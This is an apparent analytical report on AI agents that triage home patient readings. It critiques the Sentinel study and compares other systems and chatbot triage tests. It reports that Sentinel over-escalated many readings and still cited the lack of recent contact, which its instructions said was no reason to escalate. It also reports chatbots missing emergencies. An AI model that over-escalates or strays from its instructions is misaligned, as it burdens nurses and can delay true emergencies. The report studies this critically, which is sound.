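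| Emergency alerts an hour, out of 11 | Mean time for emergencies | Mean time for other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 6 | 14 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 9 | 23 minutes | 225 minutes |
| 10 | 33 minutes | 335 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | No other alerts |

With one emergency an hour, giving emergencies priority cuts their average time from 60 minutes to 10, and everybody else waits only five minutes longer. If the software labels nine of the 11 hourly alerts as emergencies and only one really is, that patient's average time more than doubles, to 23 minutes. If it labels every alert an emergency, the label no longer affects the order, and the average returns to an hour.

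The mean response time for the other alerts rises much more, from about an hour to nearly four, and some of these patients may have true emergencies that the software rated too low. Putting too many alerts in the top level therefore makes undertriage more dangerous. It may also make nurses less attentive to top-level alerts, because a nurse who finds one genuine emergency in every nine will learn to trust the label less.

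A system can add false emergencies to the emergency queue without raising extra alerts, as Sentinel does when it rates an urgent reading as an emergency. Having separate staff for emergencies, like the nurse practitioner in the blood pressure programme, keeps routine alerts from delaying emergency care, but false emergencies can still delay it. Separate staffing also loses some of the benefit of a shared list.

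### How much work do real programmes create?

Three small heart failure studies measured how much work home monitoring created for staff. None found a workload close to the queues above, but each team followed only a few dozen patients.

*Remote Patient Monitoring and Digital Therapeutics Enhancing the Continuum of Care* (Marier-Tétrault, Bebawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-week pilot in Montreal in which 32 patients with heart failure and diabetes sent readings through an app and a nurse checked the dashboard every weekday. The system raised 1,322 alerts, about three-quarters of them for blood pressure or weight. The nurse needed to look at the patient's medical record in only 41 cases. The nurse made 34 calls, which led to nine medication changes, two referrals to the emergency department and two to specialists.

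That is about 49 alerts a day per 100 patients, more than twice the rate in Tele-HF or BEAT-HF, with one call for every 39 alerts. Reviewing the dashboard for about 30 patients usually took only 15 to 30 minutes a day. Thirty patients would produce around 21 alerts per weekday, so the nurse spent roughly a minute on each. One patient could trigger several alerts on the same day, and these are easier to handle together.

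At a minute per alert, a nurse could complete far more than twelve an hour, and the queue model would predict almost no delay. Whether such quick review is safe depends on what the nurse dismissed. Two of the 32 patients were admitted to hospital with heart failure, but Marier-Tétrault and colleagues do not report whether either had an alert beforehand. The same rate of review would still take between 58 and 117 hours a day for the hypothetical vendor's 7,000 patients, not counting phone calls.

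*Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management* (Seto, Leonard et al., 2012) reports a Toronto trial in which alerts went by email to a cardiologist's mobile phone. The 50 monitored patients generated 1,678 alerts in six months, or about 19 a day per 100 patients. The cardiologist, or occasionally a nurse practitioner, made 480 calls in response. The most common action, taken 105 times, was to change a patient's medication or give instructions about it.

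Toronto's staff called patients for about two alerts in seven, while Montreal's nurse called for fewer than one in 30. The alerts themselves may explain part of the difference. Toronto's clinicians could set alert limits for each patient, and each email included the patient's symptoms, readings, medicines and latest blood tests. Toronto's cardiologist also often used the calls to teach patients, so some calls followed alerts that did not need treatment.

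The workload was also uneven. One cardiologist covered for the other for three weeks and received 311 alerts, or about 15 a day. If all 50 patients had been enrolled at once, the average would have been about nine a day. The cardiologist usually phoned within a few minutes, then replied to each email to say what had happened. These replies would show whether responses slowed as alerts accumulated, but Seto and colleagues do not report that analysis.

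Quality of life improved more in the monitored group than in the control group, but the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths or hospital stays. The improvement in quality of life may have justified the trial's workload, though a cardiologist who personally answers alerts from 50 patients could not do the same for 500.

Vuorinen, Leppänen and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Home Telemonitoring to Support Multidisciplinary Care of Heart Failure Patients*, randomised 94 patients at a Helsinki clinic. The monitored half reported their readings only once a week, so the nurse never had a large volume of data to review, but her workload still rose.

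| Average per patient over about six months | Monitored | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the nurse | 136 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Visits to the nurse | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Phone calls from the nurse | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Phone calls from the patient | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Unplanned visits to the clinic | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Time with a physician | 76 minutes | 69 minutes |

The nurse phoned patients most often to remind them to send their readings. Patients phoned to ask what their results meant or to change their diuretics. They made unplanned visits mostly because they were worried that they were getting worse. Teaching patients to use the equipment took 10 to 20 of the extra 49 minutes. Better alert software would have removed little of this work.

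In the trial by Vuorinen and colleagues, monitored patients spent an average of 0.7 days in hospital for heart failure, compared with 1.4 in usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their clinical condition was no better either, although more of them had their medicines adjusted. The trial was a weak test of hospital use because it was planned around a reduction of three days, which was impossible when the usual-care group averaged only 1.4.

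The Helsinki nurse also changed how she responded. At first she contacted a patient whenever a reading was outside the target or the patient reported a symptom. Later she called mainly when a reading differed markedly from that patient's earlier ones. This looks like sensible learning, but her calls would have declined in the same way if she had simply become tired of false alerts. To tell the two apart, a study would have to check whether any of the readings she stopped following up mattered.

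### Overtriage and deaths after bombings

None of these programmes shows that too many alerts cause deaths. The best-known evidence that overtriage can cause deaths comes from terrorist bombings, where hundreds of injured people may reach a few surgeons at once. A comparison of major bombings found that deaths among the critically injured rose almost in a straight line with overtriage, which accounted for about 85% of the variation between incidents (r² = 0.845). The natural explanation is that people with minor injuries took up beds and surgeons' time that the critically injured needed.

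Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, argues for measuring results by "critical mortality", the death rate among critically injured survivors. The death rate among all survivors makes care look better than it was, because most of them were never in danger. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 7 of the 112 initial survivors later died (6%), but all 7 were among the 19 who were critically injured, so critical mortality was 37%. It was 23% after the 1980 Bologna station bombing and under 10% after Oklahoma City in 1995.

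These attacks differed in more than sorting. Frykberg attributes Beirut's high death rate to the force of the explosion and the collapse of the building. Delay also mattered, since six of the seven later deaths were among people rescued and treated more than six hours after the blast. Only one of the 65 survivors treated early died. A larger explosion that collapses a building could cause both more deaths and more hurried sorting, even if the sorting caused none of the deaths. There were also few incidents, with few critical patients in each. After the 1994 bombing in Buenos Aires, 14 survivors had critical injuries, so one death changed critical mortality by seven percentage points.

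*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) used a computer simulation of patients arriving at trauma bays and operating rooms. It defined overtriage as the share of patients labelled critical who were not, which is 1 minus PPV. In the model, more overtriage could go with more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture, depending on the cause. For example, staff who label more patients as critical may find more of those who really are and save some of them, even though the overtriage rate rises.

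The ratio of critical patients to available treatment teams had a larger effect on deaths than the overtriage rate in every scenario. This agrees with the queue model, in which the same number of false alerts delays responses by a few minutes when staff have time to spare and by hours when they are nearly at capacity. The bombing figures cannot predict what overtriage does to home patients, because a casualty wrongly labelled critical may occupy an operating team for an hour or more when demand is highest, whereas a false alert usually takes a nurse a few minutes on an ordinary day.

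## How accurate is an AI agent that triages home readings, and how many alerts does it raise?

Software can shorten alert queues by raising fewer false alerts, provided it does not miss more patients who need help. Kim and colleagues built Sentinel to do this. Their March 2026 paper appears to be the most detailed public test of a language model triaging home readings, and it compares Sentinel with two simpler rules and six clinicians. Sentinel rated 500 past readings from 340 patients in 25 American states, and nobody had to answer its alerts.

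### How Sentinel works

Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. For each reading, the model can use 21 tools, which mostly look up parts of the patient's record. The data come from health information exchanges, the networks through which American hospitals and clinics share records, so Sentinel does not depend on one clinic's software. In the test, it always checked the basic record and opened the clinical notes for 54% of readings. It used an average of 14.2 tools on readings it rated an emergency and 8.7 on those it rated "not an issue". A typical reading took about a minute and a half and cost $0.34.

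One of the readings was a weight of 72.05 kg, which can't be interpreted without the patient's history. Sentinel found that the patient, an 87-year-old woman who took diuretics, had left hospital the day before and had previously weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. It rated the reading urgent. Most of the clinicians had rated it "not an issue", but of two physicians who later reviewed the case, one called it urgent and the other an emergency.

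Three clinicians from a panel of three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded each reading. They saw 30 days of trend charts, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, a year of clinical notes and summaries of recent phone calls, but not one another's grades or Sentinel's. The accuracy figures below cover the 467 readings that had a majority grade.

Kim and colleagues gave the same readings to two rule-based systems. The first used fixed thresholds, which combined more than 20 limits from clinical guidelines and heart failure practice with a modified hospital early warning score. Crossing almost any limit made a reading urgent. The second, an adaptive rule, compared each reading with the patient's previous 30 days. It called a reading urgent if it was more than three standard deviations from the patient's average, and an emergency if it was more than four.

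### Accuracy against the clinicians' majority

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for actionable readings | 88.5% (92 of 104) | 98.1% (102 of 104) | 18.3% (19 of 104) |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
| PPV | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Emergencies placed at the emergency level | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Exact match on all four levels | 69.4% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

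Sentinel had the best balance of the three, but it missed 12 actionable readings, while the fixed thresholds missed two. The last row makes the rules look better than they are, because a system that called every reading "not an issue" would have matched the clinicians 51.8% of the time. That is better than the adaptive rule and almost as good as the fixed thresholds.

The next table sorts each system's alerts by the grade most clinicians gave the reading. The split of Sentinel's false alerts is calculated from the paper's counts of one-level and larger disagreements.

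| Clinicians' majority grade | Sentinel's alerts | Fixed-threshold alerts | Adaptive-rule alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| Monitor | 43 | 96 | 16 |
| Not an issue | 9 | 52 | 6 |
| Total | 144 | 250 | 41 |

Sentinel performed best on readings that needed no action, raising nine alerts where the fixed thresholds raised 52. It did worse on readings that could wait for a review within two weeks, which accounted for 43 of its 52 false alerts.

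The fixed thresholds were strict, which makes Sentinel's reduction look larger. They flagged any systolic pressure above 140 and any weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day. A programme using BEAT-HF's upper systolic limits of 160 or 170 would have had fewer false alerts to remove.

Sentinel's main advantage over fixed thresholds is selectivity. Fixed thresholds would also have flagged the woman who weighed 72.05 kg, because one of them flags any weight more than 2 kg from the patient's 30-day median.

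### Why the adaptive rule missed so much

The adaptive rule stops the daily alerts from a patient whose pressure is always about 175 by treating 175 as normal for that patient. If the patient's readings have a standard deviation of 8, the rule raises an urgent alert only above 199 or below 151. A patient whose pressure swings widely has a larger standard deviation and therefore a wider normal range, although the swings may be dangerous.

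Clinicians judge a reading partly by the harm it could do, and a blood pressure or oxygen level that has been abnormal for a month may still need a response within a day. The rule missed 85 of the 104 readings the clinicians considered actionable. It rated 11 of the 24 emergencies "not an issue".

A second cause may have been that the rule rated a reading "not an issue" if the patient had fewer than ten earlier readings to compare it with. This would apply to many patients who had just started monitoring, often because they had just left hospital.

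### Alerts per 1,000 readings

Scaling the 467 graded readings up to 1,000 gives the following workload.

| Per 1,000 readings | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 308 | 535 | 88 |
| Correct alerts | 197 | 218 | 41 |
| False alerts | 111 | 317 | 47 |
| Actionable readings missed | 26 | 4 | 182 |

These figures leave out the 33 readings without a majority grade, which a working service would also have to triage. Sentinel raised an alert for 22 of the 33, and the fixed thresholds did so for 29. Across all 500 readings, Sentinel raised 332 alerts per 1,000 readings and the fixed thresholds raised 558.

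Kim and colleagues estimate that the language model would cost an organisation with 1,000 readings a day about $124,000 a year, or $340 a day. At ten minutes an alert, staff would spend about 55 hours a day on Sentinel's alerts, compared with about 93 on alerts from fixed thresholds. Saving those 38 hours is good value for the money if the team can accept missing about 21 more actionable readings a day.

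Sentinel did best at the emergency level, but the workload there would also be the hardest to meet. It classified 56 of the 467 readings as emergencies, including 23 of the 24 true emergencies. The fixed thresholds flagged all 24 as urgent, but among 250 alerts that all had the same priority. Kim and colleagues write that rule-based systems "miss entirely" such high-acuity readings, which is untrue of the fixed thresholds. About two in five of Sentinel's emergency alerts were true emergencies, compared with about one in ten of the fixed-threshold alerts.

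The clinicians had graded at least 23 of the other 33 readings on Sentinel's emergency list as urgent, so most of the false emergencies came from patients who needed a response within a day. But the emergency level requires contact within 60 minutes, and Sentinel assigned it to 12.6% of all 500 readings. At 1,000 readings a day, that rate would produce 126 such contacts. If patients sent their readings over ten waking hours, an average of 12.6 of these readings would arrive each hour, and a nurse who spent five minutes on each could complete only 12.

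Kim and colleagues did not measure clinical capacity, although they call the alert volume "manageable" and write that the data indicate it stays within that capacity. The paper doesn't report the number of nurses, the time per alert or a target for how quickly staff would finish the list. It would be more accurate to say that Sentinel raised about 40% fewer alerts than one strict set of limits.

### Would the alert rate be the same in ordinary use?

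The rate would probably be different in routine monitoring, because it depends on the mix of readings. The clinicians graded 5.1% of the readings as emergencies. If that were typical, a patient who sent one reading a day would have an emergency about every 20 days, which seems far too often for routine monitoring. Either the readings came from unusually sick patients or the clinicians used the emergency grade freely.

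If only 1% of readings were actionable and Sentinel's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would raise about 150 alerts per 1,000 readings, and 6% of those alerts would be correct.

However, specificity is unlikely to stay the same. Kim and colleagues also ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings to test its consistency, and only 10.4% of those ratings were urgent or emergency. Even if all of those alerts were false, its specificity on these readings was at least 89.6%, higher than the 85.7% in the main test. Ordinary readings may be easier to dismiss. That would reduce alert volume, but the low alert rate does not show how many actionable readings Sentinel missed.

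### Did Sentinel outperform the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues scored each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading. They kept only the readings on which those two agreed, treated their shared grade as correct, and scored Sentinel on the same readings. This design is fair because neither the clinician being scored nor Sentinel helps set the correct grade.

| Reviewer | Emergencies recognised | Actionable readings flagged | Readings rated too high |
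|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 7 of 9 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 16.2% |
| Physician 2 | 4 of 6 | 14 of 22 (64%) | 5.2% |
| Physician 3 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 26 (62%) | 10.5% |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 20.5% |
| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 of 8 | 20 of 21 (95%) | 33.6% |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 10.5% |
| Sentinel, on all the clinicians' readings | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 140 of 154 (90.9%) | 18.9% |

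Sentinel flagged 19 of the 21 actionable readings, and the second nurse practitioner flagged 20. The abstract's claim that Sentinel outperformed every clinician on both emergencies and actionable readings is therefore wrong for actionable readings. The paper's results section reports this exception and adds that the same nurse practitioner rated a third of readings too high. Sentinel rated more readings too high than four of the six clinicians did.

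The 40 emergencies are the 24 from the main analysis, with some counted more than once. A reading that all three reviewers graded as an emergency counts three times, once for each reviewer. A reading with a two-to-one vote counts once, for the dissenter. The 24 can add up to 40 only if eight were unanimous and 16 were split (8 × 3 + 16). Sentinel's 39 of 40 is therefore its 23 of 24 counted differently, and does not independently confirm that result.

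The clinicians' combined score of 24 out of 40 also depends heavily on one person. The second nurse practitioner recognised only one of eight emergencies but missed only one actionable reading, so this reviewer must have graded at least six of the other seven emergencies as urgent, which means contacting the patient within a day rather than an hour. Without this reviewer, the clinicians recognised 23 of 32 emergencies (72%), still clearly below Sentinel's rate.

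Kim and colleagues attribute Sentinel's lead to its thorough check of the record for every reading. The clinicians had no time limit, but their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. They may have worked quickly because each had 330 past readings to grade. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed somewhat, since the clinicians received a ready-made summary while Sentinel searched the record itself. A nurse on duty who could phone the patient might do better than these clinicians.

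Sentinel gave 83 of the 100 repeated readings the same level in all five runs. Each clinician graded 20 readings repeatedly. Three were more consistent than Sentinel (85%, 90% and 95%) and three were less consistent (55%, 60% and 70%), although the paper describes Sentinel as more consistent than most of them. Sentinel's consistency also came mostly from easy readings. Only 18 of its 500 ratings in that test were emergencies, too few to show whether it would reliably rate the same reading an emergency twice.

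### Were the false alerts really false?

Kim and colleagues respond to criticism of the overtriage rate mainly by arguing that the reference standard may be wrong. Two clinicians who graded the same reading chose the same level only 59.7% of the time, while a clinician and Sentinel agreed slightly more often, 62.1% of the time. One reviewer graded 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another 16%. Because clinicians disagree this much, a Sentinel grade one level above the majority is weak evidence of an error. Kim and colleagues think the measured overtriage probably overstates the true amount.

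That is a reasonable argument, but a faulty standard could also hide missed patients. Kim and colleagues tested a looser standard, which counted a reading as actionable if any of its three reviewers did. The percentages they report imply that 175 of the 500 readings qualified and that Sentinel flagged 140 of them. No reviewer considered the readings behind the other 26 of its 166 alerts actionable, so its PPV rises to 84%. But its sensitivity falls to 80%, because it raised no alert for 35 readings that at least one clinician would have acted on.

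Kim and colleagues then asked two physicians to regrade the 17 readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels above the majority. The physicians first graded separately, then resolved their disagreements together.

| Verdict on the 17 readings | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Joint verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above Sentinel's level ("justified") | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Above the majority but below Sentinel ("debatable") | 8 | 5 | 6 |
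| Same as the majority ("true overtriage") | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The abstract reports this as 100% validation of Sentinel's escalations. That figure counts the six "debatable" readings as successes, although the two physicians had jointly assigned them a lower triage level than Sentinel did. Against their joint verdict, Sentinel still overtriaged 6 of the 17 readings (35%).

The physicians were not blinded either, and could read Sentinel's full reasoning and the original clinicians' grades. A detailed argument that a patient is in danger may well persuade a doctor who would not have thought so from the record alone, and it may also be correct. To tell whether Sentinel was right or only persuasive, the researchers could have hidden its reasoning and mixed in readings on which it had agreed with the majority. The physicians regraded none of the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low, so the regrading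 could only improve Sentinel's results.

Kim and colleagues did not have people review the other 88 overtriaged readings, which Sentinel had rated one level too high, because clinicians often disagree by one level. Two language models sorted all 105 cases by clinical pattern but did not judge whether Sentinel had been right. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6, the model Sentinel runs on.

The one-level cases add to workload because 35 of Sentinel's 52 false alerts were readings it had moved from "monitor" to "urgent". If the physicians' joint verdicts were accepted, 11 to 17 of the other false alerts would count as correct and the PPV would rise from 64% to between 72% and 76%, leaving about a quarter of the alerts false.

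AnsibleHealth also handled nearly every part of the evaluation. It funded the work, its founder designed the system and co-wrote the paper, and all six clinicians who set the reference standard are co-authors. The clinicians graded without seeing Sentinel's ratings, so they could not easily have favoured it on individual readings. But the company also chose the comparison systems and which disagreements to recheck, and both choices helped Sentinel. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the data and the system are proprietary.

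The test also contains no patient outcomes. Kim and colleagues considered it impracticable to trace what happened after isolated past readings. However, the company's clinical team received every reading that a reviewer graded urgent or emergency, for evaluation and follow-up. The paper does not report what that team found, which would have helped to show who was right about those readings.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the single organisation, the single language model and the lack of results by age, sex or race.

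### Other triage systems tested in 2026

Sentinel is typical of the field in lacking a live test. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviewed agents across medicine in November and found mostly technical validation studies, early prototypes and conceptual papers, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Companies are adopting the agents anyway. A job advertisement from Cadence, a remote monitoring company, for a *Registered Nurse Supervisor* describes a "high-volume, queue-based triage environment" and mentions AI agents that work on tasks from alert review to medication changes, while clinicians control clinical decisions.

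The nearest comparison with Sentinel in home care uses an older kind of machine learning. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) analyzed the records of 526 acutely ill people who had received hospital care at home with continuous sensor monitoring. It compared staff-set thresholds with the National Early Warning Score and with an algorithm that flagged unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. An alarm counted as useful if it led to a change in treatment. The daily figures below are calculated from the paper's hourly rates.

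| | Thresholds | Early warning score | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day per 100 patients | 317 | 12 | 77 |
| PPV | 7.3% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Useful alarms a day per 100 patients | 23 | 3 | 14 |

The machine-learning alarm cut the number of alarms by three-quarters, but it produced about 40% fewer useful ones. Some of the lost alarms may have been repeats about the same problem, so the drop does not prove that it missed more patients. Its AUROC for a combined safety outcome was 0.656, better than the 0.557 for thresholds but still poor. Biofourmis, a home monitoring company, funded the study.

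Sentinel's 63.9% is much higher than any of these PPVs, but the two studies defined a correct alert differently. Kim and colleagues counted an alert as correct if clinicians thought the reading deserved a response, while the home-hospital researchers looked for a change in what staff did. The second standard is harder to meet, and continuous sensors also produce many more readings when nothing is wrong.

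*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a different design, which filters alerts from an existing monitoring system. It sends each alert to one or more of six specialist components that apply fixed clinical rules, for example one for loose oxygen probes and one for patients with chronic lung disease. A final component settles conflicts between them. The filter removed 82 of 98 false alarms (83.7%), but when a probe problem coincided with a medical condition, it passed all three false alarms on to staff.

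All 98 test cases were simulated false alarms, so the test could not detect missed emergencies. A filter that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. Misro and colleagues call this a feasibility test and plan to use 200 real cases from Britain's National Health Service next. Their main criterion for success is at least 40% fewer false escalations than a single language model, GPT-4o. Neither of their secondary criteria concerns missed emergencies, so a filter that suppressed too many alerts could still meet all three.

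*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 people with implanted heart monitors, nearly all of whom had a small recorder under the skin to look for the cause of fainting. After clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, which explains a little over half of the fall. The rest occurred because the recorders sent 745 fewer alerts in the second period. The filter itself removed 28.6% of the alerts that would have reached staff.

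Kim and colleagues plan a prospective study that will compare Sentinel's patients with earlier patients. That design has the same weakness as the RWJBarnabas comparison of two periods.

Stronger tests may come from ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. In September 2026 it chose Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build agents that support heart failure patients between visits and call in the clinical team when needed. Kim and colleagues cite the programme as a sign of official support for Sentinel's approach, although AnsibleHealth was not chosen. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently, whereas nobody has independently evaluated Sentinel.

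These agents will do more than sort readings, and at least one is built differently from Sentinel. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interpret records and talk with patients, but leaves clinical decisions to a rules engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria. The same inputs should therefore always produce the same decision, whereas Sentinel changed its rating at least once on 17 of 100 readings. The drawback is that somebody has to write a rule for every situation that matters.

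Atman will first run a study at one centre in shadow mode, where the system processes live data while staff work as usual. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, will also use shadow mode, then run randomised trials across its clinics. Shadow mode can measure alert volume on an ordinary mix of patients, which was not possible with Kim and colleagues' 500 readings. Nurses don't receive the alerts in shadow mode, so their responses can only be measured in the randomised trials.

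## Why do AI systems over-escalate, and when do they miss emergencies instead?

Sentinel rated readings above the clinicians' majority rating far more often than below it. Kim and colleagues call this a deliberate tilt towards safety, and their paper partly explains how it arose. Tests of language models in emergency departments and as consumer chatbots have often found the same tendency to over-escalate, but a few have found missed emergencies instead. Whether a test finds over-escalation or missed emergencies depends on the model, the wording of the task, the mix of cases and the reference standard.

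### A rule that favours the higher level

Sentinel's instructions included tie-breaker rules for choosing between neighbouring levels. One reading in the test came from an 82-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease, whose blood pressure was 172/117 and pulse 59. Most of the clinicians chose "monitor". Sentinel chose "emergency" and, according to Kim and colleagues, cited the rule "If immediate safety risk is uncertain but possible, choose EMERGENCY". Both physicians who later reviewed the case agreed with Sentinel. But some immediate risk is possible for almost any patient that ill, so the same rule could also lead to over-escalation.

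Decision theory shows how strong such a rule is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, treat triage as a trade-off between two costs. Let p be the probability of an emergency, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of escalating needlessly. Escalating costs (1 − p)F on average and holding back costs pM, so escalation is the cheaper choice when

p > F/(F + M)

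If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an emergency rating is a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. If "possible" means a 1% chance, Sentinel's rule implies that a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless emergency rating.

The clinicians received the same rules, so the wording of the rules cannot explain the whole gap. Because the clinicians worked quickly, they may have relied more on habit. Kim and colleagues did not run Sentinel without the tie-breaker, so the tie-breaker's effect is unknown.

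### No memory of earlier alerts, and a long record to search

In the test, Sentinel rated each reading separately. It could look up earlier measurements, phone calls and clinicians' notes, but not its own previous ratings. A nurse who had phoned a patient about swollen legs in the morning would probably see a high weight that afternoon as part of the same problem. Sentinel could take the call into account only if somebody had recorded it. Repeat alerts are a bigger problem for patients with several devices. The woman who weighed 72.05 kg also had low oxygen and raised blood pressure that day, and each reading could have triggered its own alert about the same fluid retention. Kim and colleagues did not count repeat alerts.

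A long record also gives an AI system many possible reasons for concern. The median patient had 19 documented conditions. If each condition independently had a 5% chance of suggesting a plausible but irrelevant worry on a given day, the chance of at least one such worry would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The 5% is invented, but the explanation fits the patterns that two language models found among the 105 overtriaged readings.

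| Pattern behind the higher rating | Readings |
|---|---|
| Large swings in blood pressure | 25 |
| Worsening over several days | 20 |
| Low oxygen despite supplemental oxygen | 15 |
| Recent discharge from hospital | 12 |
| No recent clinical contact | About 15 |

Sentinel could not have found any of these patterns in a single measurement. Many are good reasons to worry, and the reviewing physicians accepted several of them. The clearest mistakes were normal readings, such as 121/75, that Sentinel rated as more urgent because the patient's earlier pressures had varied widely.

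The last row is the most awkward for the developers, since Sentinel's instructions were not to escalate solely because nobody had been in touch with the patient recently. The model could still cite the gap alongside another reason, as it did for the 82-year-old woman, whose last clinical contact was six days earlier, and for the woman who had gained weight, whose last contact was over three weeks earlier. The count of 15 is approximate, but it suggests that a written prohibition on a reason for escalating may limit its influence without removing it.

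### How the test cases and the scoring affect the count

A system cannot overtriage a true emergency or undertriage a reading that needs no action. The clinicians graded 242 of the 467 readings "not an issue" and only 24 as emergencies, so Sentinel had far more chances to overtriage than to undertriage. It overtriaged 105 of the 443 readings that it could have rated too high (24%) and undertriaged 38 of the 225 that it could have rated too low (17%). Overtriage was therefore 2.8 times as common as undertriage by raw count, but only 1.4 times as common by rate. Ordinary home readings probably include an even larger share that need no action, which would raise the ratio of raw counts further without any change in the model.

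Public benchmarks often contain a larger share of emergencies than home monitoring does. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 clear cases, using four levels from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". Half of the cases (262) were emergencies, and only 77 belonged at the lowest level. Claude Opus 4.7 rated similar shares of all cases too high (7.7%) and too low (7.1%). However, it overtriaged about 15% of the non-emergencies, the only cases that could be rated too high, and undertriaged about 8% of the cases above the lowest level. A model that looks balanced on such a test may therefore raise many false alerts in home monitoring.

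Some scoring systems also fail to penalise false alerts. According to *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, the safety measure in its first version counted an error only if a model advised local treatment for a patient who needed immediate referral, so a system that referred everybody immediately would have passed. The new version adds an over-referral index, on which such a system scores 1, the worst result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised all 100 emergencies but scored 0.475 on the index.

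Kim and colleagues report Sentinel's false alerts, but Sentinel received no information about how many alerts were already waiting, so it could not become more selective when the queue was crowded. Developers who tune a system to catch emergencies without penalizing false alerts will probably produce one that escalates too readily. This is an inference from the incentives, without direct evidence from a development process.

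### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage* (Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's urgency ratings with those of nurses and a senior clinician for 100 consecutive adults in an emergency department. On the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, GPT-4's median rating was 2 and the humans' was 3, so the model tended to rate patients as more urgent.

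In a *JAMA Network Open* study, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco instead asked GPT-4 to pick the more seriously ill patient in each of 10,000 pairs of emergency visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?* reports that the model was right for 89% of pairs. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and physicians scored 86%. This is consistent with the first study, because a model could rank every pair correctly and still rate every patient one level too high.

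Later studies report both over-escalation and missed emergencies. The next table combines results from Linzmayer and colleagues with those from two smaller tests. *ALLMTS* (2026) reran two older triage prompts on GPT-5.2, using 50 scenarios. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, scored 150 answers from each of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems.

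| Test | Model | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzmayer and colleagues, 527 cases | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 31.3% |
| *ALLMTS*, 50 scenarios | GPT-5.2, first older prompt | 10% | 20% |
| | GPT-5.2, second older prompt | 18% | 24% |
| Respiratory questions, 150 answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
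| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |

The older prompts in *ALLMTS* relied on the model's own medical knowledge. The paper's own system used the same model but consulted external rules, and it made one error in the 50 scenarios. The test was small, but it suggests that some of the over-escalation came from the prompting method.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real patients, compared seven models' urgency ratings with physicians' ratings of 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by between 0.15 and 0.74 of a level. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference, but when asked who needed admission, it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians admitted. A model can therefore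 rate patients as slightly more urgent than physicians do on average and still miss many of those who are admitted.

### When chatbots miss emergencies

The best-known evidence of undertriage concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For emergencies with one clearly correct triage level, the chatbot chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also chose too high a level in 83 of 128 responses (65%) for patients who could have stayed at home.

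The 64 emergency responses came from only four case descriptions, covering a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed none of 128 in a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how the illness may progress.

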